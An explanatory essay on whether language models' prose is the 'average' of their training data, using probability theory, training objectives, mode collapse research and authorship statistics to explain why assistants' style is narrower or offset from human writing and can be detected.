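# Do language models write like the average of their training data, and is that why their style can be detected?

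## What it means for a model's writing to be average

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, as with assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many readers think they can recognise an assistant's prose on sight, and several companies sell software that tries to do the same. A common explanation for why the style would be recognisable is that a model produces the average of its training data.

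The best-known version of that explanation comes from *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024). Chiang argues that art results from making a lot of choices. A ten-thousand-word story requires roughly ten thousand choices, and a hundred-word prompt supplies perhaps a hundred, so the program has to fill in the rest. One way to do so is to take "an average of the choices that other writers have made". Chiang equates this with making the least interesting choices possible, and he thinks that is why the writing is bland.

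Chiang presents averaging as only one way to fill the gap. Another is to imitate a particular writer, which he thinks produces a derivative story. The essay drew millions of views and a round of rebuttals, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Sorry Ted Chiang, humans aren't very original either*. Others soon dropped his qualification. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, which summarizes the essay sympathetically, makes averaging the general reason that model prose is dull. The blog Still Water, defending Chiang, calls language models "averaging machines". Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide for the encyclopedia's editors, says that model output regresses to the mean, then explains the mean as the most statistically likely result. The two are different, and much of the confusion about "average" prose comes from treating them as the same.

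Joe Stech, an engineer who edits a science-fiction anthology series, argues instead in *The Information Theory Behind Why AI Writing Sucks* (2026) that the later training of assistants pushes them away from the average of English and towards a dialect of their own, which he calls the "Annotator Consensus Dialect". Idiosyncratic prose might get 5 out of 5 from one rater and 2 from another, while a symmetrical, heavily hedged answer gets 4 from everybody, so training for high ratings favours the hedged answer. In this example, the hedged answer does better because its mean rating is higher (4 against 3.5). If the split ratings were 5 and 3, the two answers would tie, and disagreement among raters would not by itself make training favour the bland one.

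Stech says he has not tested the idea, but he predicts that assistants' prose would be closer to corporate communications than to literary fiction. His publisher, Pangram, sells an AI-text detector, and his conclusion that AI voices will stay detectable for a long time suits its business. The argument may still be right, but it needs evidence from other sources.

### How a model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes in terms of probability theory how a model generates text. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it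 to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Temperature, written T, is a setting that divides the scores before the softmax:

P(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

Suppose that after "The leaves turn red in" a model gives "autumn" a probability of 0.6 and "fall" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the program writes "autumn" 60% of the time. That share is about 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and 55% at 2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Two other common settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities together reach p. These cutoffs exist because both extremes produce bad text. Ahmed and Singh (2026) note in *Entropy-Aligned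 Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* that always taking the top token tends to give repetitive and generic text, while high temperatures give incoherent text.

The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 combine the habits of everyone in the training data who wrote something similar, but no step here averages the words themselves. As a text goes on, the probabilities reflect a narrower group of writers. After "colour" and "lorry", which suggest a British writer, a good predictor will give "autumn" a probability well above 0.6.

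The probabilities come from several rounds of training. In pretraining, the developers adjust the network's billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This minimises a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which depends on the order in which the two are compared. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and so may well follow a question with more questions.

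Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of example answers. Preference tuning then trains the model on comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a check of the answer to a mathematics problem.

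Mode collapse happens when a model keeps giving a few answers although many others would be acceptable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute it partly to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good texts. If they are right, a model trained with a flawless algorithm would still learn the raters' preference for familiar text.

### Measuring style

Locating a model's style requires measuring it. The direct way is to count stylistic features, which are properties that depend little on a text's topic, such as sentence length or how often a word or grammatical construction appears. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* includes "delve" and "commendable" among the overused words. For phrases, *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "one of the most" 2,787 times in a collection of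 model text and 870 times in a human one. Raw counts depend on the size of each collection, so rates per thousand words are safer to compare. Choices between national varieties of a language are stylistic features too, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measures spelling, register and dialect grammar at each released stage of post-training.

The indirect way is to use an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Embedding similarity is the cosine between two such lists, which is near 1 when the texts are alike. Most embeddings mainly track meaning, but a style embedding comes from a network trained to ignore content. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI fiction, uses one with 768 numbers per text. Embeddings pick up patterns that nobody thought to count, but the individual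 numbers don't correspond to named features. Li and colleagues also warn that networks trained largely on web prose may exaggerate distances to literary writing.

With either method each text becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and "average" can then mean at least three things.

### Centroid, mode and typical set

The centroid of a collection of texts is the point whose value on each feature is the mean across all the texts. If half of writers say "autumn" and half say "fall", the centroid is at 50% "autumn". Most writers use one word consistently, so few texts contain an even mix, and there may be no text near the centroid.

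The mode is the single most probable output. People mean the mode when they say that a model picks the likeliest words, and it can be far from the centroid. Ahmed and Singh illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same reasoning applies to prose. Suppose a text involves twenty independent choices between a common wording, which writers use 70% of the time, and a rarer one. The most probable text uses the common wording all twenty times, but its probability is only about 0.08%. Any single text with thirteen, fourteen or fifteen common wordings is less probable, but there are so many such texts that together they make up more than 53% of everything written. The centroid is at fourteen common wordings. A writer who always chose the likeliest wording would use the common one all twenty times, almost three standard deviations above the average, and would soon stand out for never using an unusual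 phrase.

The texts near fourteen belong to the typical set, the outputs that together have almost all the probability and each have about the average log-probability. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 nearly always produces a text from this set. A real model's mode, its single most probable output, is often not usable prose. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) cites translation experiments in which the mode was usually the empty string. In *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), the mode of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, often just repeated the prompt. For two assistants built on LLaMA, the prompts with an empty mode were mostly open-ended questions. The more good answers a question has, the less probability each one gets, so an empty answer can be more probable than any one of them.

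"The model writes the average" could mean that its texts cluster around the centroid of human texts or that it chooses the most likely option at each step, and these two interpretations predict different prose.

### Centre, spread and offset

We can split the popular claim that language models write like the average of their training data into smaller claims and check them using two quantities, offset and spread. Offset is the distance between the centroids of model text and comparable human text. Spread is how much texts from one source differ from each other. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), for example, measures spread as the mean distance of texts from their group's centroid, after putting all features on a common scale.

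If Chiang's "average" is meant literally, model text should lie at the centre of human text. The claim would gain support if the centroids of model and human text were no further apart than those of two human collections of the same kind. This comparison is needed because human texts also differ from one another. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the second parts of human-written English texts differed from the first parts by an average of 1.5 points on one stylistic dimension. Some models in the same benchmark reproduced the original style very closely, so model text need not lie far from human text, though imitating a given text is easier than writing from a request alone.

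A consistent gap larger than the human yardstick would refute the claim, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which human writing is used for comparison. On the main style axis in Li and colleagues' data, stories from the New Yorker average 0.22 and those from a free self-publishing site average −1.99, so a model could be at the centre of one collection and far outside the other. The whole web is also a poor standard for short stories, because it includes product pages and forum posts that nobody would expect a story to resemble.

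**Smaller spread.** Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state this claim most clearly in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*: models get the middle of the range of good answers about right and leave out much of the rest. To test this, researchers can collect many answers to the same prompts from people and from a model, and check whether the model's answers differ less from each other than the people's do. If both sets vary equally, the claim is wrong. One convenient measure of spread is the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items in a set. Ten identical answers score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

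Comparing one model's variation with that of many writers can mislead, because any single novelist also varies less than a group. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a model with its own earlier versions. They had versions of OLMo 32B, an open model, from four successive training stages continue the same story openings five times each. For a given opening, the five continuations from the preference-tuned and final versions varied about 0.4 times as much as those from the base model. Continuations could vary this little whether they were centred on the human average or well away from it.

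Stech's dialect requires a real offset, meaning that the centre of the model's writing has moved away from that of human writing. The claim would be supported if a gap remained after the human texts were matched to the model's in genre, topic and length, and refuted if the gap closed. Li and colleagues' figures for New Yorker openings show why spread and offset need separate measurements. The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human continuations did, yet its distance from human style was the smallest of the four versions, at 0.25. By the final version, the variation had fallen to about half the human level and the distance had about doubled, to 0.52. Their distance measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions, so it depends on spread as well as position. The result is therefore good evidence that the final version writes unlike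 the human authors, but weaker evidence of how far the centre has moved.

An offset can differ from model to model. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews from six models form six distinct clusters, and the centre of Gemini 3 Pro's cluster is nearest to that of the human reviews. The clusters appear on a two-dimensional map that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so it is weak evidence of which model is closest to the human reviews. The separation between clusters is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the models don't all write like the same average of largely the same web text.

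Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same human-written openings and kept only continuations of similar length. Pangram's detector flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. This is evidence against the popular claim that averaging makes model text detectable. If that were true, base models should be the easiest to detect, because pretraining only fits a model to its data. Part of the gap may reflect the detector's training, if Pangram trained it mainly on assistants' output.

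Flagging rates also mean little without the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly labels as model-written. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a detector uses to flag text. It is the chance that a random model text scores higher than a random human one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A high AUROC shows that two sources differ in some way the detector can use, but not whether they differ in their average or their spread, because either difference can be enough for detection.

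## What training and sampling objectives predict

Each step in building and running a language model has an explicit mathematical goal, so we can work out what the model would write if that step succeeded completely. If pretraining did, the model would write text as varied as its training data. The pressure towards a narrower style comes mostly from later steps, because preference tuning favours highly rated answers and sampling settings favour likely tokens.

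### The target of pretraining

In pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If p is the distribution of the training text and q is the model's distribution, the average penalty has two parts:

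average penalty = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable the text is, and training can't change it. KL(p‖q) is the sum of p × log(p/q) over every possible outcome. It is zero if q equals p everywhere and positive otherwise, so the penalty is lowest only when the model reproduces every probability in the data.

Suppose again that 60% of writers use "autumn" in a certain place and 40% use "fall". A model that matches those shares gets an average penalty of 0.67, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "autumn" 90% gets an average penalty of 0.98, because the penalty for each "fall" rises to 2.3. A model that is certain of "autumn" gets an infinite penalty the first time somebody writes "fall". Pretraining therefore discourages a model from settling on the common choice.

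KL(p‖q) is the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), averages over the model's own output instead of the data. Textbooks call the forward version "mass covering" because it heavily penalizes omitting something that occurs in the data, and the reverse version "mode seeking" because it mainly penalizes output that the data lack. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that these descriptions hold only when the model is too simple for its target. For example, a single bell curve can't match a target with two separate peaks, so forward KL spreads it over both while reverse KL fits it to one. A model flexible enough to take any shape recovers both peaks under either version.

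The stretched bell curve is the closest thing in this mathematics to the popular idea of averaging. Its centre is the mean of the data, which may fall in the gap between the peaks, where there are hardly any data. A language model is far more flexible, because it can assign a separate probability to each token in its vocabulary and change all of them with the context. The final layer of the network can't produce every possible pattern of probabilities, a limit that researchers call the softmax bottleneck, but the model still doesn't have to merge two habits into one.

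### Two kinds of author

A flexible model could still average over authors if it failed to use the context. Suppose each document has 20 places where an author could use some construction, such as a dash instead of a comma. Half of all authors use it in 90% of those places, and the other half use it in 10%.

At the first opportunity for a dash, a model has no evidence about the author, and the right probability is 50%. If a dash appears, the author is 90% likely to be a heavy user, so the right probability for the next one is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After a second dash, it is 89%. When a model that has learned this pattern writes its own document, its first few choices serve as evidence for the later ones. Half of its documents end up using dashes at about 90% of opportunities and half at about 10%, as the human documents do.

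A model that ignored the context would be a true centroid. It would give the dash a 50% probability every time, so its documents would contain about ten dashes each. The total number of dashes would match the human total, but the spread across documents would be far too small. About 96% of the model's documents would contain between six and fourteen dashes, compared with about 1% of the human ones. Someone who compared only the total word and punctuation counts of the two collections would find no difference.

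Training strongly discourages literal averaging. Over 20 opportunities, the model that ignores context receives an average penalty of 13.9, compared with about 7.2 for the one that infers the author. A model that averages literally has failed to learn something useful, so this behavior should become rarer as models get better at prediction. It may persist where the clues to an author's habits are faint.

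Imperfect pretraining can also make a model's output too varied. Forward KL heavily penalizes giving too little probability to text that occurs in the data, so a model that can't fit the data exactly tends to spread some probability over text that nobody would write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that outputs can be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' study of fiction, in which the base model's style varied more than the human writers' did.

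### Why the most probable text is unusual

Sampling settings change a model's output even without post-training. Dividing the model's scores by a temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them. In the two-author example, this turns 0.9 into about 0.99 and 0.1 into about 0.01. The model's documents therefore end up near 99% or 1%, more extreme than those of either kind of author.

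If heavy users are 60% of authors instead of half, the human average is 58%, and as the temperature approaches zero, every document the model writes uses the dash at every opportunity. Top-p sampling can similarly eliminate rare habits. If a phrase has a 3% chance at each suitable place and the likelier options already add up to 95%, a model with a top-p of 0.95 never uses the phrase.

Low temperatures move a model's output out of the typical set and towards the mode, and the difference between the two grows with length. *Locally Typical Sampling* explains that the typical set comes to hold nearly all the probability as sequences get longer, and that it often leaves out the most probable sequence. Almost nobody would therefore write a long text that takes the most likely option every time.

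Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed the same thing in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with no post-training as an assistant. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods, including beam search, which keeps a number of promising partial texts at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step, and Self-BLEU, which is higher when the passages share more wording and so have less variety.

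| Source of text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Always the top token | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% |
| Top-k of 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |
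| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |

Human writing was much less predictable than the text from beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is a basic property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious. Passages from plain sampling were less predictable than human ones, slightly more varied, and often incoherent. They attribute this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each given a probability that is tiny but still too high. Top-k sampling with k set to 40 made the passages more alike than human texts. The model was the same throughout, so the sampling method alone can make text either more or less varied than human writing.

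*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens helps. It proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in real text. However, the threshold may also remove good tokens.

In an early direct test of plain samples against the data, Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. They compared human reference translations, plain samples and beam-search outputs on length, word frequencies and word order. The samples were reasonably similar to the human translations on these measures, while the beam-search outputs differed more and were usually too short. This is good evidence that pretraining-style learning roughly reproduces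 the overall statistics of its data, though translation leaves much less freedom than writing an essay or a story.

Eikema and Aziz also drew 1,000 samples for each sentence to measure how much of the distribution they covered. On sentences resembling the training data, the samples covered between 16% and 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Sinhala and Nepali text from other sources, they covered less than 1%, and the beam-search translation was among the 1,000 samples for fewer than one sentence in ten. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" and that it is a mistake to judge a model by it. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on using pretrained models, accepts the conclusion but not the reasoning, and looks for other causes of bad modes. A text can have a tiny probability and still be good, so low probability alone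 doesn't explain why so many modes are empty or repetitive.

Eikema and Aziz's alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, is the only method discussed here that selects a text near the middle of the model's output. It draws a set of samples and picks the one most similar, on average, to all the others. Ordinary sampling doesn't compare whole texts in this way. With 30 samples, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored about as well as beam search overall, and better for Sinhala and Nepali.

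### What reinforcement learning aims for

Preference tuning replaces the goal of matching human text with the goal of earning a high reward. In the usual form, developers start from a reference model, π_ref, and train a new model, π, to maximise

J(π) = average reward R(y) of the answers y that π writes − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The best possible π has a simple formula. Define a distribution G by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β):

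G(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log G(y) + β log Z − β log π_ref(y). When this replaces R(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π‖G)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence can't be less than zero. The maximum is therefore at π = G.

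GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the narrowness of assistants to the target distribution G, not to "mode seeking" caused by the reverse KL divergence in this objective. A flexible enough network can match G however many peaks it has, so a narrow result means that G itself was narrow. Using forward KL in the penalty gives a different formula for the target, but they show that this target can be just as concentrated. They describe two ways in which G becomes concentrated on one or a few answers.

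Small differences in reward can produce very large differences in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference between their rewards. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues say is common, a reward difference of 0.1, which raters would hardly notice, makes the higher-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

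The preferred answer need not be a common one. If four acceptable answers have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rarest gets 0.2 more reward than the others, it becomes as likely as the most common answer at a β of about 0.14. At a β of 0.1 its probability rises from 10% to 45%, and at 0.01 the model writes almost nothing else. In the same way, training on ratings could make a style that was rare in the training data become dominant because raters like it slightly more, which would create the kind of dialect that Stech describes.

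Collapse can also occur without any difference in reward. When two answers earn the same reward, exp(R/β) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the reference model. An answer that was fifteen times as likely as another before training is still fifteen times as likely afterwards, whatever the value of β. This matters for RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1. However, an unchanged ratio is a weak form of collapse. It explains why training doesn't restore an answer that was rare in the reference model, but not why a model would become narrower than it already was.

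GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to print either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up printing only one number, usually 1, which was likelier at the start. Unless the starting ratio was already extreme, the formula for the optimum can't explain this result, so the training process must have contributed to it.

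Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for why training can favor one of several equally good answers. The training signal for an answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward). Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes to wrong answers. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.6 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.4. The signal is then 0.16 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the gap between their probabilities grows even though the two answers are equally good.

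Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is inevitable, whatever the regularisation, seems too strong. The drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because every advantage then approaches zero. A KL penalty also changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps the original ratio. Their argument applies best to training with a weak penalty or none, where it helps explain results like the experiment with 1 and 2.

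*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every answer with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability in the optimum. The proof is correct, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ counts as nonzero, so the guarantee makes no difference to a reader who sees a few dozen answers.

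### Typicality bias

So far the reward has been whatever raters happen to like. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues build typicality bias into the formula by writing the reward as

r = r_true + α log π_ref

where r_true is the real usefulness of an answer and log π_ref, its log-probability under the base model, stands for how familiar it is. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for G turns exp(α log π_ref / β) into π_ref raised to the power α/β, and the optimum becomes proportional to

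π_ref^γ × exp(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and equally useful answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already likely.

Suppose the four answers in the example are all equally useful. At γ = 2, the squared probabilities are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and rescaling them raises the most common answer's share from 40% to 53%. At γ = 5, its share is 79%, and the rarest answer's share falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. If the answers have nothing in common, the output's Vendi score, which is its effective number of distinct answers, falls from 3.6 to 2.9 at γ = 2 and to 1.8 at γ = 5.

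*Verbalized Sampling* compares this effect to a low temperature, but temperature acts on one token at a time, while γ acts on whole answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers begin with "The" and continue in six equally likely ways, and 40% begin with "Once" and all continue identically. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the share of "Once" to 31%. A γ of 2 raises it to 73%, because that single answer was four times as likely as any of the other six. Sharpening whole answers therefore favors stock responses that have few variants.

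The evidence for a positive α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and found that the more helpful answer tended to be the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more probable than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates of α were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

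These results make a preference for familiar text quite believable, but they don't show that raters favour familiarity for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness and grammar, and a clear, grammatical answer is likely to be both more probable and more helpful. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect real quality. In a further test on four preference datasets and five base models, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability about 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That test didn't control for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

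The size of the effect on a real model is even less certain. The formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the HelpSteer estimates use the average per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the whole answer's log-probability. If the reward is on the same scale as in the estimates, γ is about 1.03 at a β of 0.1, which would hardly be noticeable, but nearly 4 at a β of 0.001. HelpSteer is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for any particular amount of sharpening.

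### Can a higher temperature undo it?

If sharpening works like a low temperature, raising the temperature would help when the sharpening is mild. But *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found much larger gaps between the options' scores when assistants were asked to choose evenly. More than 94% of the calls returned the same option, and in some cases its score before the softmax exceeded the alternative's by more than 14. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to about 1,100 to one, and reaching two to one would take a temperature of about 20. At that temperature, the other tokens in the vocabulary would together be far more likely than the two options.

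In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined why this happens in 14 language models. They used tasks such as naming a random US state, where they could list every valid answer and calculate its exact probability. The models concentrated their probability on a few valid answers and spread the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid ones. Raising the temperature shifted probability away from those few answers, but much of it went to invalid ones.

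For the state-naming task, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. A cutoff set to the number of valid tokens at each step could therefore recover perfect variety with no errors, but none of the standard cutoffs did. In open-ended writing, valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the ranking, so no cutoff could separate them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used another language model to judge validity there, so that result is less certain than the ones for states and digits. They leave open how much of the problem comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

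### Towards the mode, away from the centroid

Sharpening reduces spread, but it doesn't generally bring text closer to the human average. Suppose the four answers from before have average sentence lengths of 12, 16, 20 and 30 words, with the shortest sentences in the most common answer. The mean over the original distribution is 16.6 words. It falls to 14.9 at γ = 2 and 13.0 at γ = 5, approaching the most common answer's 12 words. The output would become narrower without shifting away from the original mean only if the most common answer had sentences of about 16.6 words.

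Sharpening can't easily explain every habit of assistants, though. If a word is slightly more common than its alternatives, as "autumn" might be over "fall", sharpening makes the model choose it almost always. But a word like "delve" is seldom the most likely choice in ordinary human prose, so a model that only sharpened its training data should use it less than people do. If assistants overuse such words, the more plausible causes are the example answers in supervised fine-tuning or a reward that favours the style they occur in.

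## Why a narrow or displaced style can be detected

Slight differences between model and human text in many features can together be strong evidence, so a detector doesn't need a telltale word like "delve".

### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose we knew the probability of every possible text under two sources, a model and human writers. We could then classify a text by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the model divided by its probability under human writers. If the two sources are equally common, a ratio above 1 points to the model and a ratio below 1 to a person. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that no other rule makes fewer errors on average, and that some errors are unavoidable whenever both sources can produce the same text.

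Nobody knows these probabilities for whole texts, so detectors approximate the ratio, for instance from measured features. If the features are independent, the ratio for the text is the product of the ratios for each feature, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, used this method on the Federalist papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote 12 of them. Sentence length could not distinguish the two men, because Hamilton's undisputed papers averaged 34.55 words per sentence and Madison's 34.59. Mosteller and Wallace counted individual words instead. In a simplified example, they suppose that Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. The probability that the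 word appears four times in a 2,000-word paper is then 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote it and 0.0153 if Madison did, so this one word gives odds of about ten to one for Madison.

Mosteller and Wallace's main analysis combined 30 words and favoured Madison for all 12 papers, though they considered the evidence for one of them weak. It also classified all 98 papers of known authorship correctly, but the word rates came from those same papers. A simpler analysis with 20 words was a fairer test because they held back about half of the known papers. The gap between the two authors' average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations on the papers used to choose the words to 4.5 on the papers held back, but the scores still didn't overlap.

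The best single word for distinguishing Hamilton from Madison was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. But a group of eight common words, including "to", "of" and "by", provided more evidence than "upon". Mosteller and Wallace credit most of the method's strength to "fairly modest contributions from many variables".

### Why average text is unusual

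Suppose a detector measures 100 independent features, each following a bell curve and scaled so that human texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A text's squared distance from the human average is the sum of its 100 squared values. For human texts, each square averages 1, so the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. About 99% of human texts have a squared distance between 67 and 140.

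Suppose a model has the same mean as humans on every feature but only 0.7 times the spread. Each square then averages 0.7², or 0.49, so the squared distance averages 49, with a standard deviation of about 7. A detector that flagged every text below 68.5 would wrongly flag about 0.7% of human texts and miss about 0.5% of the model's. With only one of the features, the best possible detector would be right 58.5% of the time.

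As with the typical set, few texts are near the point of highest probability. A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, explains that a space with many dimensions has very little volume near its centre. In this example, only about four human texts in a million have a squared distance from the centre below 49, so a text that was average in every respect would be extremely unusual.

Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, showed the same effect in human bodies. Daniels searched measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel for men who were average on ten dimensions that matter for clothing. "Average" meant within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which included roughly the middle 30% on most dimensions. Of the 1,055 men of average height, 302 also had an average chest. Only 28 men were left after five measurements, two after nine, and none after all ten. Daniels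 then checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men and found that 38 were outside the middle 40% of the population.

### How a small offset adds up

A model can be detectable even if its texts vary as much as human ones. Suppose its mean is 0.3 standard deviations away from the human mean on each of the 100 features, with the same spread. For the height of Daniels's men, that shift would be less than 2 cm. The AUROC from a single feature is only 0.58, barely better than guessing.

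If the detector adds up all 100 features, counting each in the direction of its shift, human texts average a total of 0 and the model's average 30. Both totals have a standard deviation of 10, so the gap is three standard deviations. The AUROC is the probability that a random model text has a higher total than a random human text. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 10√2, so its average of 30 is 3/√2 standard deviations above zero. On a bell curve, that gives an AUROC of about 0.98. Even at this AUROC, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts would miss about a quarter of the model's.

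An offset of δ on each of n independent features produces a gap of δ√n, so halving the offset quadruples the number of features needed for the same accuracy.

The table compares the squared distance from the human centroid for four sources, all with 100 independent features.

| Source | Average squared distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 100 | 14 |
| Same centre, 0.7 of the spread | 49 | 7 |
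| Offset of 0.3, full spread | 109 | 15 |
| Offset of 0.3, 0.7 of the spread | 58 | 8 |

The offset alone barely changes a text's distance from the human centre, so a detector needs examples of the model's writing to learn which way the features have shifted. A detector trained only on human texts could identify the narrow source in the second row, because that source's texts are unusually close to the centre.

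The source in the last row has an average that differs from the human average, yet its typical text is closer to the human average than all but about one in 4,000 human texts. A model's individual texts can therefore be unusually close to the human average even if the model's own average is different.

### When features move together

These calculations assume independent features, but features of real prose are correlated. For example, texts with long words often have long sentences too. In an extreme case, the 100 features might be 20 independent habits that the detector counts five times each. The squared distance for human texts would still average 100, but its standard deviation would rise from 14 to 32. For the narrow source, the standard deviation would rise from 7 to about 15. The best threshold would then wrongly flag about 15% of human texts and miss about 11% of the model's. The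 AUROC for the offset source would fall from 0.98 to 0.83.

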